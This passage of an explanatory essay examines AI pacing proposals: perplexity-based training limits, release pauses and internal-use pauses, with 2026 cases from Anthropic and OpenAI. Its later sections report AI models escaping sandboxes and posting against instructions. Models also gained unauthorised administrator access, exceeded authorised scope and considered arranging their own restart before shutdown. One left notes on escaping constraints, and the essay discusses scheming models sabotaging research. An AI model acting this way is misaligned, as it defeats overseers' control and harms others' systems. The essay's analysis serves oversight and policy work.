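He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on a new limit and milestone.

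If developers adopted this, it would be a scaling pause with a trigger and a condition for ending it. But Pachocki set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted, and he didn't say that the limit should be 0.70. He also left open exactly what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). "A successor to CoT monitors" is a weak condition for ending the pause, because a developer in a hurry could call any new monitoring tool a successor.

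### What perplexity leaves out

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki concedes four weaknesses of perplexity: scores are hard to compare between developers, it doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

The most serious problem with a perplexity limit is probably that it misses everything outside pretraining. A model that reasons step by step before answering can do far more than one that doesn't, but its perplexity is the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, meaning RL and other training after pretraining.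 A limit set in 2023 a little below GPT-4's perplexity might therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable GPT-5.2.

Pretraining has mattered more since then. Mowshowitz describes a huge improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so a limit on loss would constrain OpenAI more now than it would have in 2024. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that it might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

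That test data is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, held back from training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code may be a good stand-in for general ability, but a developer that wanted to stay above a limit could train on less code and more biology, which would worsen its score while making the model more dangerous in another respect.

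*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that even on a single task, the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one, because perplexity also rewards confidence. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 51% every time, so it always answers correctly, and its loss is 0.67. Model B gives the right answer 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth, so it gets the tenth wrong, but its average loss is only 0.10. B would score far better than A on Pachocki's scale. Such effects probably matter less over a large body of text, but they could matter when two models score close to a limit.

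Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, but this minimum is unknown. Lowering loss from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.60, but only a fifth if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so evenly spaced limits on loss would allow a larger leap at each step.

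### How tokenizers change the score

Developers use different tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the tokenizer produces.

If two models from different companies each have a total loss of 760 nats on the same text, they predicted it equally well. But if one company's tokenizer cuts the text into 1,000 tokens and the other's cuts it into 1,300, the first model's loss is 0.76 nats per token and the second's is about 0.58. Under a common rule to stop scaling once loss falls to 0.70 nats per token, the first company could go on training better models, while the second would already be past the limit.

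Real tokenizers differ by about this much. In May 2025, ZDNet Korea's *GPT보다 싸다던 클로드, 총비용 30% 더 높아* reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about 16% more tokens than OpenAI's GPT-4o for ordinary English articles and 30% more for Python code. The gap was widest on code, the kind of text that OpenAI uses for its scores. Both models are old now, and their successors may differ.

In the forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) argued that a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models significantly closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Three defenders of OpenAI's proposal replied that it wasn't a specific rule and would be easy to adjust. Davidmanheim answered that people making a good-faith proposal shouldn't leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

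The arithmetic is easy to fix by measuring loss per character instead of per token. If the text has 4,000 characters, both models lose 0.19 nats per character. This would also prevent developers from changing their scores by switching tokenizers. A developer with a total loss of 680 nats on 1,000 tokens reports 0.68 nats per token, but with a tokenizer that split the same text into 900 tokens, it would report 0.76 without having changed how well the model predicts. Choosing a common text is harder, because each developer trains on a different mixture of data and would do best on text that resembles its own.

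### A qualified endorsement from the AI Futures Project

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, assesses a simple version of the idea in which, for at least the next few months, developers would train no model with lower perplexity than existing ones. It concludes that this "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals".

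They aren't much concerned about two of Pachocki's worries. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. Perplexity doesn't show when a model becomes dangerous, but this doesn't concern them because they want to slow down now anyway. A developer that wants to pause only once danger is near can't dismiss the second problem so easily.

They worried more about companies gaming the perplexity measure. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but subtler ones might be hard even to define. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train a model for something other than predicting the next token, which would worsen the model's perplexity as a side effect. So auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train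 the model further to recover abilities that the company had hidden.

Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably go on to build smarter systems despite the cap. They think this makes the proposal incomplete rather than harmful, because developers could add limits on post-training later. But developers might not agree to more limits once they have the first, and they could use a weak standard as an excuse for not adopting a stronger one. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the benefit of having any real standard most likely outweighs it.

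Their group's earlier proposals mostly limit a company's research. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Another would require companies to spend perhaps 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they must publish, leaving only 5% for private work on capabilities. A company that used the published share to build better models would be sharing its discoveries with every competitor.

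This would be a drastic change, since Epoch AI estimates that serving customers took only about a quarter of OpenAI's own compute spending in 2024. Companies could also try to disguise research as sales, for instance by having an outside customer generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project proposes banning that and putting auditors inside the companies.

It also considers letting AI research use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Its preferred arrangement in principle is a cap on risk itself, with outside assessors estimating the danger from each company's operations. Its example is a maximum existential risk of 1% a month, which it acknowledges is enormous compared with what aviation regulators allow. Unlike a fixed cap on compute or perplexity, this would let a company advance when it had strong evidence of safety. But the estimates would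 be partly subjective, companies would press the assessors to lower them, and a government could use them to punish a firm it disliked.

### What builds up during a pause

The best-known objection to a scaling pause is that progress continues without being visible. Chips improve and researchers collect ideas they aren't allowed to use at full scale, then developers apply all these improvements at once when the pause ends. People call the unused improvements an overhang.

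PauseAI quotes Nora Belrose's version of the argument. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of graphics-chip computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year one. Capabilities might jump suddenly when the pause ended, leaving people little time to notice and correct problems.

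In a shorter pause, better training methods would matter more than better hardware. Over two years, hardware progress at Belrose's rate would increase the compute a fixed budget buys by a factor of about 1.7. If training methods became twice as efficient each year, they would add a factor of four, so a developer with the same budget could train with the equivalent of about seven times as much compute when the pause ended.

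That sevenfold gain would also have come without the pause, and sooner. The objection is therefore about the sudden jump, and Larsen and colleagues note that an overhang makes a pause harmful overall only if faster progress later outweighs the extra time gained first. The value of that time also depends on how people use it. If they develop better monitoring, they will be better prepared for the jump, but a two-year pause without useful safety work would achieve little.

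The overhang may also be smaller than the calculation suggests. Researchers can't fully test an idea about very large models without training one, and companies may buy fewer advanced chips if they can't use them to train better products. PauseAI would also pause relevant improvements in hardware and algorithms, though it concedes that software is harder to trace. Larsen and colleagues also want to limit research on pretraining algorithms. They note that Pachocki's version builds up somewhat less overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because post-training could continue.

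How the pause ends makes a large difference. A government could raise the limit in steps so that developers use the accumulated improvements gradually. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers caps that rise from the start, because nobody knows in advance when slowing down will be most valuable, and a complete pause too early would also keep people from finding out.

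However, gradual release works only while the limit holds. Somebody could steal or leak the unused ideas, or one company could break the limit and catch up very quickly. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that a pause would probably end suddenly if China obtained the accumulated algorithms, so he would limit AI research itself rather than the models companies train. This risk is the strongest part of the objection, since the temptation to break a scaling pause grows with the overhang. But it applies to other slowdowns too. Companies that move chips from research to customers can move them back, and those that hold finished models in reserve can release them all at once.

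### Pacing instead of stopping

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI development without setting a limit on scaling. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

He changed his mind about slowing down for two reasons. AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

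His plan has three steps: evaluators inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, then limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which helps outsiders check promises about pace but doesn't slow progress by itself. The essay set no number for how fast progress should be.

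In the November sequel, Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help with research on later ones, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile report on the essay. Such a rule would allow at most four to six rounds a year of one model helping to build the next, and fewer once training time is included. It would not limit how capable models could become. The rule avoids having to define "more powerful than GPT-4", but it gives no protection if a single round produces a dangerous leap.

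Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that rival executives Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the September essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. Agreeing with the general direction required little of the executives. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Those releases give little sign that Google had slowed down, though they don't show how fast it was training new models.

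In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety work requires. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei estimated in November that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Unless that lead grows, even the year or two he hopes for would probably require China to slow down too.

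## Withholding a model from release

When a developer considers a release pause, it has already paid to train the model and taken the risks of training it. It still has to decide who may use the model, and it has several options between giving everyone access and giving no one access.

### Degrees of withholding

| Degree | Who can use the model | Risks removed | Risks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Staff only | Misuse by customers, copying by rivals | Theft of the model, accidents inside the company |
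| Selected partners | Staff and approved organisations | Most misuse and copying | Theft, accidents, and misuse by anyone who gets into a partner's account |
| Blocked capabilities | Everyone, but the model refuses some requests | Some misuse, while the blocks hold | Theft, accidents, ways round the blocks, copying of everything else |
| Postponement | Staff only, until a later date | Misuse and copying, until that date | Theft and accidents throughout |
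| Withdrawal | Staff only, after customers have had it | Further misuse and copying | Theft, accidents, and harm already done |

Rivals can copy a released model by collecting many of its answers and training their own model to imitate them. They can't do this if they can't send the model questions.

Developers often combine two of these degrees. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly to organisations it had verified. Both use the same underlying model, according to TecAdmin (2026), but Mythos has fewer safeguards on hacking and biology.

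In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, released the full model that November.

Withholding a model, even entirely, does little to prevent its theft, because its parameters sit on the developer's servers whether or not customers can use it. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, which American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned of break-ins by foreign states, of disloyal insiders and of people applying for jobs under false identities. Withholding a model may even make its theft more dangerous, because other software companies won't have had the chance to use it to find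 their own security weaknesses. Giving selected defenders access reduces that problem.

Withholding a model from release does not prevent accidents during testing, such as those in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic counted four such models in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own tests, according to *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios). They included attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

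### What a week of delay costs

Suppose a developer earns $70 billion a year and expects a new model to add 10%. The model would bring in $7 billion a year, so each week of delay forgoes:

$7 billion ÷ 52 ≈ $135 million

In this example, a four-week delay costs about $540 million in sales, and a three-month delay about $1.75 billion. The company in the example is close to Anthropic's size. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year.

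The $135 million covers only the additional sales. The developer's older models keep selling, and the other $70 billion is safe as long as existing customers stay, which many probably will for a while. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months, but that switching costs last longer because companies have built Anthropic's coding tool into the systems they use to test and ship software.

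Anthropic's third quarter is a rough test of this. Mowshowitz thinks the company's models had fallen behind in practical quality and links this to slower growth, though revenue still rose 45% in three months. Anthropic also released new models during the quarter, so the case doesn't show how a company would do with nothing new to sell.

Some customers could still leave. Many of Anthropic's customers aren't bound by long contracts and can stop spending at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). If the delay in the example drives away 2% of existing business, the developer loses another $27 million a week, and the loss continues after the launch until those customers return.

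### Compute freed by not serving a model

A model that nobody outside the company can use also needs far fewer chips. Suppose the company would spend 40% of the new model's revenue, or $54 million a week, on the computing power to run it. At the $2.50 per chip-hour used in the earlier example, that would pay for about 129,000 chips running day and night, more than the 100,000 in the example training run.

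A developer that already has the chips for the launch can use them for experiments or training instead, so a release pause can speed up development of the next model. If using the chips for research is worth as much as the chips cost, the pause costs $81 million a week instead of $135 million. A developer that would have rented extra chips for the launch saves the rent, but its research speeds up only if it rents them anyway.

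Anthropic is closer to the first situation. It has signed non-cancellable deals for chips and data centres, some lasting ten years, and must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The Los Angeles Times puts the total at roughly $500 billion, while Mills gives $750 billion. Withholding a model therefore saves Anthropic little on computing, but it frees capacity that its researchers would want.

The lost sales would eventually limit how many chips a developer could buy, but perhaps not soon. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. The $540 million lost to a four-week delay is 0.4% of that.

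Anyone who wants AI development to slow down should therefore be wary of release pauses, especially since staff can keep using the withheld model. This matters much less to someone worried mainly about criminals using the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model at hacking, to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Anthropic worried that the same ability would help attackers. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) reports that the group began with about 50 partners and later added about 150 more organisations. R&D World reported that in June the model was still available only to Glasswing members, at a subsidised price.

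Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* claims that an unauthorised group got around the restriction on the day Anthropic announced the model, by using a contractor's access to an outside supplier's systems. If so, the group could use the model but had not stolen a copy, and Anthropic could still cut off its access. Every partner and supplier adds people who have access, so the security of a release to 200 organisations depends partly on the organisation with the weakest password security.

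Anthropic released a safer version to the public in June. Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Anthropic has kept the two-tier arrangement since then, including with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It first restricted access to a whole model, but the lasting restriction covers only a few of the model's abilities. This is much easier for a company to sustain because it can still sell the other abilities to everyone else.

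### GPT-6 Astra's delay and staged access

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it was slowing work on Astra, and Axios reported that it still intended to release the model eventually. On 1 September OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and had used the time to strengthen protections against criminals using Astra to attack computer systems and against Astra doing so without being asked. The company now judged the safeguards sufficient. It began the rollout on 3 September, according to AFP.

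OpenAI hadn't published a release date for Astra, so those 27 days don't measure the delay. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would otherwise have launched it in mid-August or on the same day in September.

OpenAI also withheld some capabilities at launch. A small group of testers would get the advanced hacking features first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. The version for everyone else refuses more requests. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate software to catch the remaining attempts, about one in 12, and on monitoring that can stop a task partway through. It warned customers that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

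The delay led to specific changes in the product, supported by measurements, but OpenAI made those measurements itself and also decided when they were good enough.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had scrapped the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

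This problem differs from the one that delayed GPT-6 Astra. If the danger is that criminals will ask a model for help, a developer can check who its customers are or block certain requests. Neither measure does much to stop a model from exceeding its instructions, since it could do so while working on an ordinary task for an honest customer. That may be why OpenAI shelved this version instead of releasing it in stages.

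TecAdmin reports that on 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter cyber safeguards, which OpenAI says restrict some legitimate security research. If the October release would otherwise have gone ahead on schedule, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra. GPT-6 Astra was available in the meantime, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue the improvement would have earned.

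To judge whether OpenAI has fixed the fault reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders would need to see the tests that model failed and the new model's results on them. Stricter limits on hacking requests don't show that the fault is fixed.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, in June 2026. It went offline a few days later, but Anthropic hadn't chosen to pause it. On 12 June the federal government ordered the company to suspend its two most powerful models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter post by itbb from that month.

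The order was an export control, a rule governments normally use to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue against it. The two sides disagreed about how serious a flaw in the model was.

The government and Anthropic were already feuding before the June order. In February President Trump said he was directing federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company wouldn't allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). After the order Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, posted that "every passing day" proved his department right to have dropped Anthropic. The feud gives some reason to doubt that safety was the government's only motive, though it doesn't show that the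 flaw was minor.

In either case, the suspension is not evidence that Anthropic is willing to withdraw a profitable model, because the company fought the order. itbb points out that outsiders could easily mistake it for a pause under the company's own rules, since customers lose access either way. A pause under those rules would stop work on the next model and begin before a release instead of after one. The suspension also interrupted the product line only temporarily. Anthropic later sold Fable 5.1 and then replaced it with Fable 5.2.

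### Anthropic's hold on general releases

Amodei announced a release pause in the same November essay as Anthropic's training delay. The company has put off the general release of some frontier models until it is better at detecting and preventing misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) treats the release pause as the main news.

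CyberScoop, a security news site, confused the two decisions when it summarised Johnson's article on the essay, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), as news that Anthropic had delayed a model's release by six weeks. Six weeks is the minimum delay to the training run, which will start in January at the earliest, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). A model that Anthropic hasn't started training can't be ready for release in January, and the release pause has no set end date because it depends on progress against misuse.

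Anthropic announced the hold only three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, so it had a new product on sale. The pause will probably cost it little at first, but the cost will rise if rivals release better models before Anthropic is satisfied with its safeguards.

### Telling a safety pause from other delays

A company might also hold back a model because it lacks the chips to serve it, because the product isn't good enough, or because calling a model "too dangerous to release" is good advertising, and several of these motives can apply at once. Outsiders can't observe motives, but they can ask what the company would have done if it had only one of them.

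A chip shortage can't explain why the developer reserves Mythos 5.2 for verified security firms. It sells the same underlying model to everyone else as Fable 5.2, at the same price, and an organisation that fails verification can use just as many chips through Fable. A company that was merely short of chips would gain nothing from this restriction and would instead raise its prices or cap how much each customer could use.

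A shortage of computing power could partly explain the earlier decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic released no public version of that model, and it acknowledges in its prospectus that it has underestimated its need for computing power. Serving some 200 organisations, even at a subsidised price, must have taken far fewer chips than serving the public. Anthropic may have sincerely feared misuse and also been unable to launch the model widely.

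Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, because a developer that calls its model dangerous is also telling investors that it is powerful. The claim is easier to assess if someone outside the company can confirm the danger. OpenAI reported that Astra found and exploited two previously unknown software flaws during one evaluation. OpenAI also said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers, who can judge whether the flaws are real. Confirming the ability wouldn't settle why OpenAI publicised it, but it would show that there was reason for caution.

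Not all investors see such warnings as good advertising. Axios, citing The Information, reported that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his talk of doom. Another investor found the warnings credible.

Commercial and safety reasons overlap most in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. An assistant that goes beyond what its user authorised is both dangerous and a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might also have shelved it. Holding back abilities that customers would pay for is better evidence of caution. OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking features are therefore stronger evidence than its decision to shelve the later version, although the shelving attracted more attention.

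Outsiders can also judge a delay better when they know what the company had planned. The Journal's report gave a month for GPT-6.1 Astra's release, so they at least know that the model didn't come out as intended. For GPT-6 Astra, they had a public reason for the delay but no original date. The published accounts of Anthropic's November hold give a general reason, but no planned launch date or test that the safeguards must pass.

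### What Anthropic told investors

Companies can be sued for misleading investors, so a prospectus is a useful check on their other public statements. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it couldn't guarantee it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict.

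It also warned that it might discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. This is an argument for releasing models in stages, since a developer can withdraw a model from 200 partners more cheaply than from millions of customers.

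These are warnings to investors, and none commits Anthropic to withhold a model under a specific condition. They would protect the company from complaints if it released a model that caused harm, and also if it lost money by holding one back.

Anthropic has financial reasons both to release a model and to withhold it. It told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best models, and that the models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. Some of its computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and Mills reports that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. A few weeks without a new model wouldn't cause such defaults, but a long delay during a slump in sales might.

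Shareholders, on the other hand, have little power to force a release. Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes, according to the Los Angeles Times, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote them. The founders can therefore choose to give up $540 million for a safer launch, but ordinary shareholders who wanted more caution couldn't impose it on them either.

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. He also thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Five weeks after filing it, Anthropic delayed a training run and held back some releases without waiting for its rivals. Both steps were modest, but they went further than he had expected.

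## Limiting a model's use inside the company

A developer that withholds a model from customers often lets its own staff keep using it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment and defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The users can be employees or other AI systems. Stopping this use requires an internal-use pause, and a developer can announce a release pause without one.

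### What staff and agents do with an unreleased model

Much of the work is programming. Staff have the model write and repair code, set up and run experiments, and analyse the results. They can also use it to generate and sort training data or to help design chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the model's progress to an employee's career. A new employee fixes a button reported as broken, a more experienced one finds out why a network slows under heavy load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next. A model that can do the second kind of task can work as an agent, pursuing a goal for hours while a person checks on it occasionally.

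Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Lines of code are a crude measure, since a model can write most of the code while people make most of the decisions. The company has since tried to measure who does the research itself, and presents the results in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

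Anthropic used Slack messages and other work records to rate tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude was at level 4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It was at level 3 or higher for more than 90% of the work and at level 5 for none of it. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

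All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for producing them and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. METR (2026) reviewed the research and development section of Anthropic's February risk report, which included a staff survey that was an earlier attempt to measure Claude's contribution. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people judge such questions poorly. The rise from 1% to 26% is large enough that Claude's share of the work probably did grow, but the exact numbers deserve little weight. They also cover Claude in general, so they don't show how much of the work unreleased models did.

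The share of computing power that OpenAI uses to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold over six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

### Progress during a release pause

All of this continues during a release pause, perhaps with extra chips that would otherwise have served customers. Suppose a developer needs six months to build each new model. It spends three months on work that its newest model can speed up, such as coding, and three on work that the model can't speed up, such as waiting for training runs and having people check results. If the model makes the first kind of work three times as fast, the developer needs only four months.

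Suppose the developer finishes model A in January and releases nothing for a year. If staff use each new model as soon as it is ready, they will have built three successors to A by the following January. If they are allowed to use only older models, they will have built two. The public still has the model before A, so it is four generations behind in the first case and three in the second. An internal-use pause narrows the gap in this example but doesn't close it, because the developer is still training new models.

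Even if the newest model did its part of the work instantly, each generation would still take three months. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A stronger internal model may therefore speed up research less than its abilities suggest, although the bottleneck also gives a company a reason to review less. In the example, development still becomes one and a half times as fast, even though the model can't do the whole job alone. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

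How far public knowledge lags depends on what the developer publishes. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it still published test results, and R&D World reported that the model led on 17 of 18 benchmarks. Outsiders couldn't use the model but knew roughly how good it was. OpenAI was more selective. In May, it praised an internal model for a mathematical discovery. By then the model had escaped its sandbox and posted on a public website, but OpenAI didn't disclose this until July, at least ten weeks after it happened.

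### Mathematics from unreleased models

Mathematics provides the best public evidence of what unreleased models can do, because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that helped produce it.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematical library, certified that the proof was correct and proved the right statement, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used several independent checking programs. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*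 (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

Nobody outside the company has confirmed how much Claude contributed. Alpöge says he steered the research, while Claude supplied the crucial steps and "far outpaced me" near the end, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He admits he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, which makes his account more believable. His announcement didn't identify the version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mills (2026) describes it as an unreleased research version in *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report based largely on anonymous sources.

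OpenAI's May discovery disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. Mills also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate hundreds of mathematical proofs. These proofs are best treated as OpenAI's claims until other mathematicians have checked them.

The model that disproved the conjecture also produced a smaller result that is closer to AI research. In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it devised a better schedule for shrinking the adjustments towards the end of training. Other contestants tested and adopted the method, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) lists six later record entries that cite it. They learned about it only because the model had published it against OpenAI's instructions. Otherwise the company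 could have kept the method to itself.

### Why a withheld model may be more dangerous

Criminals are generally less likely to misuse a model that only a few thousand employees can use than one available to millions of customers. But some researchers think a withheld model can be more dangerous overall, because of what it can access and what the company uses it for.

A developer that releases a model normally uses it internally too, so releasing it doesn't remove the internal dangers. The argument that a model is more dangerous inside the company if it is unreleased therefore depends on developers being less careful with a model that no customer will see, or on its faults going unnoticed for longer. There is some evidence for both.

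Stix and colleagues point out that an internal model may have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the version customers get. Researchers often test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual guardrails, and a disloyal employee or an intruder could use one to plan a cyberattack. Internal models also work near the company's most sensitive systems. In October 2026, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI described three incidents, for which it is the only source. One internal model reached a chip-design server during an evaluation. Another copied source code out of a protected environment during reinforcement learning. A third, working as a researcher's assistant, read on Slack that its instance might be shut down and considered arranging its own restart, but decided against it and told the researcher about the coming interruption. An OpenAI researcher said the third case didn't yet count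 as misalignment, though such thinking could make other incidents worse.

The developer also uses the model to build its successors. A model that writes the code for experiments could change some numbers, hide an inconvenient result or mislead researchers. Such sabotage would be hard to catch because researchers don't know beforehand what an experiment should show. Stix and colleagues worry most about a company unknowingly giving this work to a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, or even using it to replace safety researchers. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on escaping the company's constraints. Leaving notes is much less serious than sabotaging a successor, but these notes also seem to have been meant to influence future models, which is what worries these researchers.

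When a developer withholds a model, its own staff have to find most of the problems, without the thousands of customers and academics who start testing a released model on its first day. OpenAI has begun to let some outsiders in. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months there. Among other things, they will assess the claim that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use.

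Stix and colleagues also warn that a company automating its research in private could get far ahead of its competitors and gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions before outsiders noticed. This is the most speculative part of their case, since it assumes that automation speeds up research enormously and that the company can hide the results.

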